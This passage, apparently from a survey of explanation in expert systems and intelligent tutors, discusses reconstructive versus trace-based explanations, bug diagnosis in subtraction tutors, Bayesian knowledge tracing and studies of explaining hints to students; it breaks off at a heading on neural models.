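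If no recommendation passes the first two tests, RIETO reports that it has no explanation. If some pass but all of those conflict with the plan, it reports that it cannot justify the value and lists the recommendations that favour a different value. This is an advantage over a trace, which would only show the rule that produced the value.

The third test can also hide disagreement. If one recommendation supports the value and five oppose it, the answer to "why?" includes only the supporting one. To see the opposing advice, the user has to propose a specific alternative and ask "why not?", or ask for everything in the knowledge base that applies to the setting. Kühn and Birk acknowledge that the test introduces a bias in favour of the given plan.

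They also ask whether this kind of explanation deceives the user. They accept the objection for developers, who need the trace to check that the program uses its knowledge correctly, but argue that end users mainly need to know how good the plan is. They compare three plans: the one that would work best in practice, the one the planner produced, and the one for which RIETO has the most convincing arguments. In their view, a gap between the last two matters less to the user than how far each is from the best plan.

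They expect RIETO's preferred plan to be better than the planner's, because RIETO evaluates one setting at a time and can use knowledge that the planner had to leave out to find any solution. They present this as a reasonable assumption and report no trial supporting it. A setting that looks best by itself may be wrong for the plan as a whole, for instance if a faster cut wears out a tool that a later cut needs.

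### Judging reasoning that never happened

Much of the dispute is about what an explanation should describe. Wick distinguishes world explanations, such as an account of how the heart works, from decision explanations, which describe the steps behind a solution. The carburettor account is a good world explanation of why the car stopped, but it misleads a driver who takes it for a decision explanation and believes that the program reasoned about carburettors.

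Wick and Thompson's own definition can lead to this confusion. As Kühn and Birk quote it, an explanation takes the operation of an information-processing system as input and produces a description of that operation. Kühn and Birk think this defines trace-based explanations well but is misleading for reconstructive ones. Wick went further in 1994, writing that if the system's strategy is too complicated for a user, "a second more understandable approach could be substituted" when explaining the solution. The user would then be judging a strategy that the system had not followed.

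A faulty version of the car program shows the harm this can do. Suppose its builder replaces the three rules with one: if the engine spluttered before it stopped, the fuel filter is clogged. This rule is wrong, because an empty tank also makes an engine splutter. But the explainer can still give the sound argument that the engine was not getting fuel and the tank was not empty, so the filter must be clogged.

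| | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| What the driver enters | Engine spluttered, gauge half full | Engine spluttered, gauge at zero |
| What the program concludes | Clogged filter | Clogged filter |
| What its rule used | The spluttering | The spluttering |
| What the explainer can argue | No fuel reached the engine, the tank was not empty, so the filter is clogged | Nothing that supports the conclusion |

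On Monday the answer may well be right, and the driver reads a sound argument for it but wrongly concludes that the program uses the fuel gauge. On Friday the program again diagnoses a blocked filter. If the driver asks for an explanation, the explainer cannot build one, and the driver may discover the fault. But a driver who has come to trust the program may not ask, and will replace a clean filter when the car only needs petrol. The trace would have revealed the bad rule on Monday, before it led to a wrong diagnosis.

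Kühn and Birk's defence does not cover this case because it concerns the quality of a single plan, and people who use a program repeatedly also form expectations about what it will do next. Moore and Paris based their fidelity requirement on trust, and here the driver trusts the program because of a check that it never makes.

Hypothetical questions raise the same problem. Participants at the 1993 workshop that Wick summarises concluded that, for some classes of user, an explainer that uses reconstruction need not consult the system's actual method to answer "what if" and "why not" questions. If the driver asks on Monday what the program would have concluded with an empty tank, the explainer's argument implies that the program would not have blamed the filter, when in fact it would have.

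Fennel and Johannes fall between the two sides. They think an explanation can leave out parts of the reasoning but should give at least a "feeling" for the structure of the problem and the kind of search the system used. This standard would rule out Wick's substituted strategy, but it would still allow the false account given to the driver. That account correctly describes the general course of the search, from the symptom to the fuel system to the filter, and is wrong only about whether the program checked the tank.

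### A false reason for a true rule

The discredited memory aid "bacteria eat glucose" raises a different problem, because it misdescribes the disease rather than a program. Clancey explains that it works by comparing bacteria to larger organisms, which people already know eat food. The rule it helps people remember, that low glucose points to bacterial rather than fungal or viral meningitis, still holds.

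A student can safely use the phrase to recall the rule, but could make mistakes by reasoning from it. Fungi also live on sugars, so the analogy doesn't explain why low glucose should point to bacteria rather than fungi.

Clancey describes a similar case in which an expert explained MYCIN's table for protein in the spinal fluid. The expert's most general explanation was that an infection of the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production. This helps a student remember that high protein is a sign of infection, but it does not explain why the table treats a reading below 41 as evidence for viral meningitis (0.7), which is also an infection of those membranes. To understand that, the student needs the expert's more detailed explanation, that low protein suggests an acute process and high protein a severe or long-lasting one.

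Southwick defends such useful untruths. Children learn about centrifugal force because it accounts for things they have noticed, and he sees no need for a physicist to tell them that it is not a true force. That is reasonable for children, but a medical student will eventually have to decide when a rule applies, so a teacher should present "bacteria eat glucose" as a memory aid and give the accepted mechanism separately, or admit that it is unknown.

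### When a rebuilt explanation is acceptable

The program should label a rebuilt explanation as rebuilt. For the car, "a clogged filter would account for these symptoms" is honest, but "the program checked the tank and then concluded that the filter was clogged" is false. The label has to be in the explanation itself, because a driver is unlikely to read a manual on how the explainer works.

The explanation should also give as reasons only facts that the trace shows the program used, and it should include every condition that could have changed the answer. On Monday, the explainer could then cite only the spluttering, which does not point to the filter without some evidence about the tank. That gap would expose the bad rule. A language model that writes a rationale after giving its answer is harder to restrict in this way, because it keeps no comparable record of rules used.

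Barzilay and colleagues kept the explanation closer to the reasoning in the Security Assistant, a program that recommends protection for computer systems. It has a separate set of concepts for explanation, but the expert system fills them in while it reasons, so no second process has to construct an explanation afterwards. In one example, the program recommends security measures at a site called Ramstein and explains that they prevent illegal logins, which could lead to illegal access and then to someone altering or substituting a data file.

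Even this method can leave out important information. When the expert system reasons about a defence, it links the defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it prevents that damage, and the kinds of damage that would cancel the defence. The "prevents" link in the explanation connects only the defence and the damage. A reader could therefore learn that a defence prevents illegal logins but not what would disable it.

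Users should also be able to see the original trace. RIETO does not answer "how?" questions because Kühn and Birk wanted a purely reconstructive tool, and they treat the trace as something for developers. But a physician responsible for a prescription may also need the trace when an answer looks wrong. A program could show the reconstructed explanation first, offer the trace on request, and label each so that the user knows which one describes what the program did.

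## Generating hints and error messages in a tutoring system

A tutoring system's message about a mistake can be wrong about how the system solved the problem or about how the student went wrong. The system can log its own solution, as MYCIN logged its rules, but it has to infer the student's thinking from a few entries on a screen.

### Solvers with and without reasons

SOPHIE, a 1970s program, taught students to find faults in electronic circuits. Brown and Burton write in *SOPHIE* that much of its reasoning came from simulation models combined with many "procedural specialists", pieces of code that each handled one kind of task. The simulator calculated voltages and currents numerically. If a student proposed that a particular transistor had failed, SOPHIE could simulate the circuit with that fault and compare the results with the measurements the student had already taken.

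SOPHIE could therefore report faithfully that the proposed fault would produce a voltage different from the student's measurement. The same calculation could not supply the reason, because a simulator solves equations for the whole circuit at once instead of following causes from one component to the next, as a technician does. Any causal explanation had to come from separate knowledge, and nothing in the equations ensured that this knowledge agreed with the simulation.

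EL, a circuit-analysis program of the same period, worked more like an engineer. *Heuristic Techniques in Computer Aided Circuit Analysis* (Sussman and Stallman) describes how it made one local deduction at a time and could explain any result in terms of its own qualitative reasoning. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems Based Upon Qualitative Model Evolutions* (White and Frederiksen, 1986) proposed basing tutors on qualitative models, which can both simulate a circuit and explain its behaviour. In *Towards Tutor Compilers* (1991), Forbus wanted to combine qualitative and quantitative methods in "self-explanatory simulations".

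John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, divided the problem solvers inside tutoring systems into three kinds. A black-box expert reaches correct answers through calculations that a student would not understand, as SOPHIE's simulator did. A glass-box expert, such as the MYCIN rules that GUIDON taught from, reasons with pieces of knowledge that people can read. A cognitive model solves the problem in the steps a competent student would take.

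A faithful report of how a glass-box program solved a problem may still be useless as a hint, because the program may search in a way that no student could imitate. A tutor built on a cognitive model solves problems by the method it teaches, so a student can use a faithful report of its next step as a hint.

### Model tracing

*Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes Cognitive Tutors, a family of programs from Carnegie Mellon, as problem-solving environments built around models of the knowledge students are acquiring. The models consist of if-then rules, which psychologists call production rules. The production rule is the central concept in Anderson's theory of problem-solving skill (*Problem Solving and Learning*, 1993).

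A simplified tutor for written subtraction shows how such rules produce feedback. The student is working on 52 − 27 and can cross out digits as well as fill in the answer. After each entry, the tutor does the following:

1. It runs its rules on the current state of the problem to find every step they would allow. Correct rules allow crossing out the 5 and writing 4. A buggy rule allows taking the smaller digit from the larger in any column.
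2. If the student's step matches a correct rule, the tutor accepts it and says nothing more.
3. If the step matches only a buggy rule, the tutor prints the message attached to that rule.
4. If the step matches no rule, the tutor marks it as wrong without giving a reason.
5. If the student needs help, the tutor uses its correct rules to find a next step and gives hints about it, each more specific than the last. It might first ask whether 7 can come out of 2, then explain that a ten can come from the next column, and finally tell the student to change the 5 to 4 and the 2 to 12.

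The last hint tells the student the step so that nobody stays stuck, but some designers restrict access to it. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, describes a programming tutor with eight levels of help, from encouragement to a complete working solution. Students can reach the top level only if an instructor switches it on.

The hints and error messages in a model-tracing tutor usually come from templates that a person wrote for each rule. The program fills in the digits, so the numbers match the step, but the rest of the sentence can stop matching the rule. Some people learned to subtract by "equal additions", in which 52 − 27 becomes 12 − 7 in the ones column and 5 − 3 in the tens. If a programmer changed the borrowing rule to use this method but didn't update the template, the hint would still tell students to take a ten from the next column.

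A tutor without rules for equal additions will mark a step as wrong when a student using that method changes the 2 in 27 to a 3. The mark is faithful to the tutor's reasoning, since the step matched no correct rule, but the student will take it to mean that the arithmetic is wrong, even though it is correct.

Accepting a step can also be a mistake. Suppose the student writes 5 in the ones column without crossing anything out. The student could have computed 12 − 7 or, by the buggy rule, 7 − 2. The tutor accepts the entry because it matches a correct rule, so a student who used the wrong method gets no warning.

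### Constraints, solution graphs and earlier students

Writing a cognitive model takes a great deal of work. Pisan contrasts Cognitive Tutors, which need such a model, with constraint-based tutoring, which checks the student's work against a description of what a correct solution looks like. In programming, that description takes almost no work to produce because compilers and test suites already exist.

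A constraint has two conditions and a message. The first condition determines when the constraint applies, and the second specifies what must then be true. In the subtraction 52 − 27, one constraint might apply when the student has changed the 2 to 12, and require that the 5 has become 4. If it has not, the tutor prints the message, perhaps "After you take a ten from the tens column, that column has one ten fewer." Another constraint could apply to any finished answer and require that the answer plus the number taken away equals the starting number. An answer of 35 fails because 35 + 27 is 62, not 52.

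A constraint-based tutor can generate an error message without solving the problem step by step or deciding how the student went wrong. The message is faithful as long as it describes only what the constraint tests. But a person writes the message by hand and can easily claim more than that. For example, "You forgot to check your answer" is wrong if the student did check it, but badly. The message can also go out of date if someone edits the constraint's conditions.

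In a tutor with hand-authored solution graphs, the author works through a problem and the program records each step as a link between two states. The author then adds other acceptable routes and common errors, and attaches hints to the links. The tutor matches the student's steps to the graph. It has no general knowledge of subtraction, so it can only explain a step with the text the author wrote for that link. If the author copies the graph for 52 − 27 to make a new exercise, 64 − 28, and forgets to update the hint for the ones column, the tutor will tell students to take 7 from 12 instead of 8 from 14. Authors can reduce this risk by using variables for the digits.

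Data-driven tutors build the graph from the recorded work of earlier students. The best-known example is the Hint Factory, which Tiffany Barnes and John Stamper developed for a logic tutor. It gives finished solutions a high score and each step a small penalty, then passes the scores back through the graph. When a student asks for help, it finds the neighbouring state with the best score and uses a template to suggest moving there. If no earlier student reached the current state, it cannot give a hint.

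Because the program fills the template directly from the recommended step, the hint always matches the step chosen from the data. However, the data contain no reason for the step. For example, students can solve 3x + 6 = 15 by first subtracting 6 or first dividing everything by 3, and both routes take two steps. If earlier students made fewer mistakes after subtracting, the program will recommend subtracting. A faithful explanation would be that students who subtracted first were more likely to finish. If a designer added "because you must remove the constant first", that reason would be both invented and false.

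### One wrong answer, two possible mistakes

A message about subtraction, like the one about rounding in the algebra example, can accurately describe the tutor's reasoning but be wrong about the student.

Suppose a child answers 35 to 52 − 27, instead of 25. The child may have subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so 7 − 2 gave 5 and 5 − 2 gave 3. Or the child may have borrowed a ten to make 12 − 7 = 5, then forgotten to reduce the 5 in the tens column. If the tutor prints "You borrowed but forgot to reduce the tens", the message may accurately reflect that the answer matched this buggy rule. But a child who subtracted 2 from 7 never borrowed, and may not understand the message.

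Subtracting the smaller ones digit from the larger and borrowing without reducing the tens are different mistakes that can produce the same answer. If the upper ones digit is a and the lower is b, with b larger, the first mistake gives b − a in the ones column and the second gives 10 + a − b. These are equal only when b − a = 5, as with 7 and 2. Both mistakes leave the tens column unchanged. In 64 − 28, the ones digits differ by 4, so the first mistake gives 44 and the second gives 46.

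Teachers face the same difficulty. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose errors had seemed random to his teacher for much of the school year. When a column added up to more than 9, he wrote down the carried digit and dropped the units. One word problem asked for the total of the distance a family had travelled, 2975 miles, and the distance still to go, 1828 miles. He correctly chose to add but answered 3191, because 5 + 8 = 13 became 1, 7 + 2 gave 9, 9 + 8 = 17 became 1, and 2 + 1 gave 3. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well as arithmetic.

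### Choosing problems that separate the bugs

Brown and colleagues analysed such errors with BUGGY, a program built on a "procedural network". The network divides a skill into small procedures and stores faulty versions of them alongside the correct ones. Replacing a correct procedure with a faulty one produces a program that makes the corresponding mistake on any problem. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) aim to explain why a student is making a mistake as well as identify it.

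Because BUGGY could run each bug on any problem, its developers could see in advance which problems would tell bugs apart. This table adds a third bug, writing 0 whenever the upper digit is too small:

| Problem | Correct method | Smaller digit from larger | Borrow without reducing the tens | Write 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 − 23 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 52 − 27 | 25 | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| 64 − 28 | 36 | 44 | 46 | 40 |

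The first problem can't distinguish between the methods, because it needs no borrowing. On the second, the correct method and the third bug each give a distinct answer, but the other two bugs give the same one. The third problem gives a different answer for every method, so a diagnostic program should choose it. DEBUGGY, BUGGY's successor, took a child's completed test and searched for the bug or combination of bugs that best reproduced the answers. An interactive version chose new problems as the child worked, to distinguish between the explanations that still fitted the child's answers.

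*Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) describes a strict standard for diagnosis. Saying that a child has a bug means predicting which problems the child will get wrong and the digits of each wrong answer, and the bug has to account for an entire test. The paper distinguishes bugs from slips, which are unintended errors such as misremembering 7 − 3. A single answer of 35 is far too little evidence by this standard, but a tutor that comments on every error may have nothing else.

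PIXIE, an algebra tutor, used the same method in live teaching. Before a session, it combined correct and buggy rules in all the meaningful orders and stored the answers each combination would give (Moore and Sleeman, 1988, *Enhancing PIXIE's Tutoring Capabilities*). Order matters because a student can apply a correct operation too early, for instance by adding the 3 and the 4 in 3 + 4x = 8 to get 7x = 8. During the session, PIXIE looked up the student's wrong answer to find the combinations that produced it.

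PIXIE's developers also wrote a generator that searched for equations to which as many combinations as possible would give different answers. For example, two different methods gave the same answer to 3x + 4x = 21 but different answers to 6x + 3x = 36. The search became harder as the developers added buggy rules, and some pairs of methods gave identical answers whatever the numbers were.

A test item can also distinguish only between bugs that the program contains. PIXIE could not recognise a new bug during a session. If an answer matched no stored answer, PIXIE retaught the problem, and the developers could later add the error by hand if it was consistent. If a new bug gave the same answer as a stored one, the student would get the stored bug's diagnosis. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors had failed to diagnose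 about half of the children they analysed.

### Bugs that come and go

Choosing a second problem helps only if the child uses the same method on it. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, reports that analyses of thousands of students found 76 different subtraction bugs, and that many were unstable. In one study he classified children by whether a stable bug explained their errors. The last column below is calculated from his figures:

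| School grade | Had stable bugs | Had no bugs | Stable bugs among children who were not bug-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 49% | 19% | 60% |
| Fourth | 27% | 39% | 44% |
| Fifth | 13% | 60% | 33% |

VanLehn says stable bugs became less common because more of the older children knew the correct method. That can't be the whole explanation, because stable bugs also became less common among the children who still had trouble. By fifth grade, a tutor that assumed a child who still had trouble was following a fixed faulty method would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time.

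Children who had the same bug throughout a test often had it again two days later, and a few still had it after six months. Others changed methods in the middle of a test. One child borrowed without reducing any other column on three problems, borrowed correctly on two, and borrowed from the leftmost column on seven later problems. This last method gives 166 for 365 − 109 instead of 256, because the ten added to the ones column is taken from the hundreds column instead of the tens.

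VanLehn proposed that the child had one gap in a stable procedure and kept improvising around it. The textbooks in his sample introduced borrowing only with two-column problems, where the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost. A child who had learned both conditions got stuck on a three-column problem, because no column met both. The child could drop either condition or skip the step. Dropping "next to the left" produced the leftmost-column bug, and dropping "leftmost" happened to give the correct method.

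If this is right, a message such as "you always borrow from the leftmost column" would have been accurate about those seven answers but wrong about the cause, because the child made up that method to get unstuck and did not hold it as a settled belief. The same gap produced all three methods, so a hint about which column to borrow from would have helped whichever one the child had just tried. VanLehn conjectured that students turn the help they get at such moments into a new part of their procedure, although he called most of this newer theory speculation. He also thought children could learn a bug from their own improvised steps, which would be a reason to give help early.

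### Does naming the mistake help?

Diagnosing a student's error correctly takes effort, so researchers have asked whether students learn more from it. *Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students* (Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues, 1989) compared two ways for human tutors to deal with errors in linear algebra. The tutor either identified the student's error and explained why it was wrong, or explained the correct procedure again regardless of the type of error. *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring* (Nicolson, 1992) reports that both groups did better than a control group that got no help, and that the two methods were equally effective. Sleeman and colleagues concluded that a conventional program would do as well as an intelligent tutor for teaching based on rules and procedures.

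Nicolson tested the question with a program called SUMIT, so that the diagnosis would be the only difference between the groups. SUMIT took children through written arithmetic one digit at a time and did not let them continue until they had entered the correct digit. Nicolson gave a class of nine-year-olds a subtraction test, ranked them by score and divided them into two matched groups of about 11. Each child then used SUMIT alone for two 30-minute sessions and took an equivalent written test.

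One group used a version that responded to an error with a short diagnostic message. The other group's version displayed "Bad luck, please try again". Both versions gave general help with the correct method, normally after three errors on a problem.

| Measure | Diagnostic messages | "Please try again" | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in test score | 0.75 standard deviations | 0.30 standard deviations | No significant difference between groups |
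| Number of bugs on the written test | Larger reduction | Smaller reduction | Significant difference (p < 0.05) |

With so few children, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in scores. The finding about bugs is also fragile. It leaves out children who had scored 29 or 30 out of 30 at the start, and Nicolson notes that a few weak pupils accounted for most of the improvement. One went from 5 out of 30 to full marks. He also attributes most of the learning in both groups to SUMIT itself and considers the contribution of diagnosis secondary.

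He suggests several reasons why his result differed from the algebra studies. SUMIT's messages were brief, while the human tutors' explanations of errors were long and left less time for teaching the right method. SUMIT's list of bugs came from mistakes children had made with an earlier version of the program. Stronger pupils may only need to know that an answer is wrong, since they can find a careless slip themselves, but weaker pupils may respond to "try again" by inventing a faulty repair.

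Neither experiment shows that the diagnoses were accurate. In Nicolson's example from addition, a child who leaves out the carried 1 gets a reminder to add it in. The reminder contains the correct next step, so it could help a child who had made the error for some other reason. To find out whether accuracy matters, an experimenter would need a third group whose messages were equally specific and brief but named the wrong bug.

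SUMIT also showed how an interface can create the errors that a tutor diagnoses. The most common subtraction bug in Nicolson's data occurred during borrowing. In 45 − 27, the child should have taken 1 from the 4 but instead worked out 4 − 2. Nicolson thought this happened only on the computer. If he was right, a tutor that reported the error to a teacher as a misunderstanding of subtraction would be wrong, because the child was confused about the screen.

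### Avoiding a false diagnosis

The simplest precaution is to ask the student. When only one combination of rules matched a wrong answer, PIXIE displayed the method and asked whether it resembled the student's own. If the student said yes, PIXIE explained the error; otherwise, it retaught the problem. When several combinations matched, the original version gave no error-specific help, because its developers would rather withhold it than correct a mistake the student hadn't made.

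A later version looked at the student's written steps as well as the answer. If more than one method still fitted, it asked the student to redo the problem and show more working. If that failed, it displayed the remaining methods one at a time. Moore and Sleeman acknowledge that this could burden students with reading, and that students often rejected the methods they saw. Students' answers are also imperfect evidence of how they solved the problem. The physicians whom Clancey's group interviewed had trouble reconstructing their own reasons, and a nine-year-old may agree with whatever the computer suggests.

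A tutor can also get evidence that doesn't depend on the student's memory by setting another problem. After the answer 35, it could set 64 − 28 and name a bug only if the student answers 44 or 46. This need not interrupt the lesson, since the mathematics platform that Sales and Heffernan study in *When the Finish Line Moves* can already give students a similar problem immediately after a wrong answer. A tutor could choose that problem's digits so that each likely bug produces a different answer. If the student answers correctly, the first error remains unexplained, which is a good reason not to name a bug. However, the student has to wait for specific feedback and may practise the mistake once more.

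A tutor that has to respond at once can limit what it claims. It can say "You would get 35 if you borrowed a ten but left the 5 unchanged", which is true whatever the student did. It can also say "You may have forgotten to reduce the tens" while other explanations remain possible. But it should drop the "may" when the evidence is strong. If every message is hedged, students can't tell a diagnosis that fits one answer from one that has predicted ten in a row.

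The tutor can also mention only what the possible mistakes have in common. In both explanations of 35, the child leaves the 5 in the tens column unchanged, so "check the tens column" is sound advice either way. It will not be enough for a child who subtracted 2 from 7, because that child got the right ones digit by luck and will make the same mistake on 64 − 28.

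## Explaining a tutor's estimate of the student and its choice of help

A tutor also has to judge a student over many answers to decide whether to set another problem, offer help or move on to a new topic. The student often sees this judgment only as a coloured bar beside the name of a skill.

The easiest rule to explain is a count of consecutive correct answers. Williamson and Kizilcec (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Transparency in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, report that the learning platforms ASSISTments and Khan Academy chose to treat a skill as learned after a run of correct answers, such as three in a row. "You got three right in a row" is then a complete and faithful explanation. But the count doesn't account for lucky guesses, and one careless slip resets it to zero.

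### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Corbett and Anderson proposed a more careful estimate in 1994, now called Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT). According to *pyBKT* (2021), the original article did not use a particular statistical framework, and the name came later because the formulas agree with Bayes' theorem.

BKT assumes that a student either has or has not mastered a skill. The tutor cannot observe which, so it calculates a probability of mastery from the student's right and wrong answers. It needs four numbers, shown here with invented values for borrowing in subtraction:

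| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (L) | Probability that the student had mastered the skill before the first question | 0.40 |
| Slip (S) | Probability of a wrong answer despite mastery | 0.10 |
| Guess (G) | Probability of a right answer without mastery | 0.20 |
| Learning (T) | Probability that a student without mastery gains it after a question | 0.15 |

*Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (2018) gives the formulas for one update, where P is the estimate just after an answer:

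- After a right answer: P = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]
- After a wrong answer: P = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]
- After either, to allow for learning: new L = P + (1 − P)T

In an example with 100 students, 40 have mastered borrowing, and 36 of them answer correctly. The other 60 have not, but 12 of them guess correctly. Of the 48 right answers, 36 come from students who have mastered borrowing, so a right answer raises the estimate from 0.40 to 36/48 = 0.75. The learning step then adds 15 percent of the remaining 0.25, raising the estimate to about 0.79.

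Among the wrong answers, 4 are slips and 48 come from students without mastery. A wrong answer therefore lowers the estimate to 4/52 = 0.08, and the learning step then raises it to 0.22.

The tutor moves on when the estimate passes a threshold, which Williamson and Kizilcec set at 0.95. A second right answer takes this student from 0.79 to 0.952, so the tutor moves on after two questions. If the questions were true-or-false and the guess value were 0.50, the student would need five right answers in a row. So the same answers can lead to different decisions, depending on numbers the student never sees.

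### What a skill bar hides

A faithful message after the first right answer would be: "You answered correctly, so our estimate of the chance that you have mastered borrowing went up from 40% to 79%. Four points of that increase come from our assumption that students sometimes learn from a question." Telling the student "You know 79% of borrowing" would be wrong, because BKT treats a skill as either mastered or not mastered. The bar does not predict a score either. When the estimate is 79%, the predicted chance of a right answer to the next question is 75%.

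After a wrong answer, the bar shows 22 percent, and 14 of those 22 points come from the learning assumption. The bar can never fall below 15 percent, however many questions this student gets wrong.

The bar also doesn't show the order of the answers. A student who gets one question right and the next one wrong ends at 0.42, while a student who gets the first wrong and the second right ends at 0.62. If they compare screens, they will see different bars for the same score.

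The starting value of 40 percent is not evidence about the individual student. *Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021) notes that Corbett and Anderson estimated the four parameters from the data of all their students. An accurate label for a new student's bar would be "typical for students starting this topic".

*Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) explains that standard BKT also assumes that students never forget a mastered skill and that mastering one skill has no effect on another. So when a wrong answer lowers the estimate, it becomes less likely, under the model, that the student ever had the skill. "You seem to have forgotten how to borrow" would be an invented reason, even if it sounded plausible to a student back from the summer holidays. A tutor could say it faithfully only if its model included forgetting, as the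 version in *StanBKT* (2026) does.

Takami, Flanagan and Dai, in *Toward Educational Explainable Recommender System*, propose generating explanations for recommended exercises from BKT's parameters, which at least keeps the explanation close to the numbers behind the estimate. In an experiment, Williamson and Kizilcec asked people recruited online to imagine preparing for an important exam, and analysed responses from 136 of them. Everyone read about the three-in-a-row rule and about BKT, but only some got a detailed explanation of BKT, a chart of the changing estimate, or both. Participants who got both rated BKT as more accurate, compared with the simpler rule, and had more confidence in the study app. The evidence for an effect on trust was weaker (p = 0.076), and their ratings of how well they understood BKT did not change significantly.

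The detailed explanation listed question difficulty, the number of hints and response time among the data that BKT uses, but the standard four-parameter model uses none of these. This description probably made BKT sound more thorough than it is, and the study cannot show whether an accurate one would have inspired as much confidence.

Describing the model's limits can reduce students' trust in it. Yeh, Cowit and Howley (2023), in *Designing for Student Understanding of Learning Analytics Algorithms*, taught 64 undergraduates about BKT with a long account of its limits, a short one or none. The group with the short account trusted BKT least. Knowing more about the limits does not seem to explain this, because the group with the long account trusted BKT more than the short-account group and also scored higher on questions about the limits (0.94, against 0.92 for the short account and 0.88 for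 none). The long account was interactive and the short one was text with pictures, so the difference in trust may come from the presentation.

### Student models that learners can inspect or dispute

An open learner model is a student model that learners can see. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018) gives two purposes of these models: to encourage students to reflect on their own knowledge, and to let them correct the model when it is wrong. TARDIS, which coaches people for job interviews, serves only the first. It shows learners its assessment of their behaviour and a timeline of the signals it detected and how it interpreted them, but they cannot change any of it. The timeline still makes the assessment easier to challenge, because learners can see which signals the program misread.

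*Towards Mining Creative Thinking Patterns from Educational Data* (2022) describes models that give learners more control. Students can change the assessment themselves in an editable model, but in a negotiated model they and the system have to agree on it. A student can challenge an assessment, and if the system disagrees, it sets a question on the disputed topic.

This procedure suits BKT well. Suppose the student, whose bar is at 22 percent, objects that the wrong answer was a typing mistake. The tutor sets another problem, the student gets it right, and the usual formula raises the estimate to 62 percent. The explanation stays faithful because only an answer changed the number. If the student could drag the bar to 95 percent instead, the tutor would have to label that figure as the student's own. Otherwise, later explanations would wrongly present it as BKT's estimate.

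Giving students more control does not necessarily increase their trust. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) mentions anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutor more when they could not change its assessment of them. *TrueLearn* (2023) notes that users also differ in how well they understand these displays.

### A tutor that explains why it gave a hint

An open learner model shows the tutor's estimate of the student but does not explain how the tutor uses it. Conati and colleagues added explanations of this use to a program that teaches university students an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, in which each variable must have a value that breaks no rules. Students explore the algorithm with buttons that run a step, solve the problem automatically or reset it.

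The program decides when to step in by comparing a student's behaviour with that of 110 earlier students. A clustering algorithm divided those students into those who learned more and those who learned less, and another method found rules typical of each group, such as "frequently resetting the problem" for the lower-learning group. After every action, the program scores the current student against both sets of rules. If the student fits the lower-learning group better, the program picks the hint whose matching rules have the greatest total weight. The student then has 40 actions to respond before the program may repeat the hint more forcefully.

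A student who gets a hint can click "Why am I delivered this hint?" and move through up to six pages. In the published example, the student matches lower-learning rules with a total weight of 432 out of 1383, a score of 0.31, and no higher-learning rules. The page on hint selection ranks "use Reset less frequently" at 98, ahead of two alternatives at 87 and 18. The program takes these figures from its live model of the student, so they are a trace of the decision in MYCIN's sense. (The formula in the paper counts the rules a student does *not* match, but this must be a misprint, since the text and the example both count the matches.)

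The designers wanted the explanations to be accurate and complete without overwhelming students, so they gave up some completeness by leaving out how the clustering and rule-finding worked. A student can see that frequent resetting counted against them, but not whether resetting harms learning. Struggling students may simply reset more often. The classifier was also wrong for about 16 percent of students in an earlier evaluation, and an explanation can accurately describe how it classified a student even when the classification is wrong.

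Conati and colleagues recruited 72 students, of whom 25 received no hints because the program judged that they did not need any. Of the other 47, 30 could open explanations and 17 could not. Six of the 30 never opened one, so the comparison was between 24 students and 17:

| Measure | Result with explanations |
|---|---|
| Wanting the hints again | Higher (p = 0.004) |
| Finding the hints helpful | Higher (p = 0.002) |
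| Trusting the program to give appropriate hints | Higher (p = 0.009) |
| Understanding why the hints came | No significant difference |
| Learning, as a share of the possible gain | 0.49 against 0.45, no significant difference |

Leaving out the six students may have inflated the ratings. Some of them ignored the explanations because they did not want the hints, and one wrote that the hint was not useful. Students with the same opinion would have stayed in the control group and lowered its average.

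The effects also varied with personality and ability. Students with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy demanding mental work, spent longer looking at the explanations. Strong readers found the hints less confusing with explanations, while weaker readers found them more confusing, which is unsurprising given how much text there was. Students low in conscientiousness tended to learn more with explanations, and highly conscientious students tended to learn less. This last result is fragile (p = 0.035) because the researchers tested eleven traits. If none had any effect, there would still be around a 40 percent chance of at least one passing the 0.05 level.

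*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) reports a follow-up study of 39 students who were low in both need for cognition and conscientiousness. For 23 of them, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint, and a message encouraged them to stay if they closed it within 27 seconds. The other 16 had to click to open it, as in the earlier study. After the researchers excluded three students who received no hints, the first group looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, and the second group for 7 seconds. The first group also achieved 0.7 of the possible learning gain, compared with 0.2 for the second.

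That difference, 2.88 standard deviations, is extraordinarily large for a change in how a window opens, and it needs replication in a larger study. Bahel and colleagues also found that students who looked longer learned more, but they calculated this correlation across both groups together. Because one group was higher on both measures, the correlation could appear even if looking longer made no difference within either group. The two control students who spent longest on the later pages learned very little.

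They also describe a study by Hostetter and colleagues in which a probability tutor gave students one-sentence reasons to follow its suggestions, such as a suggestion to let the tutor solve a problem. Students who cared most about learning got different reasons from those who cared most about efficiency, and the tailored explanations improved learning. The reasons explain why a suggestion is worth following, which may differ from why the tutor made it. As with Moore and Paris's persuasive planner, they could all be true and still omit the tutor's actual basis for the suggestion.

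### Why neural models need explanations added afterwards

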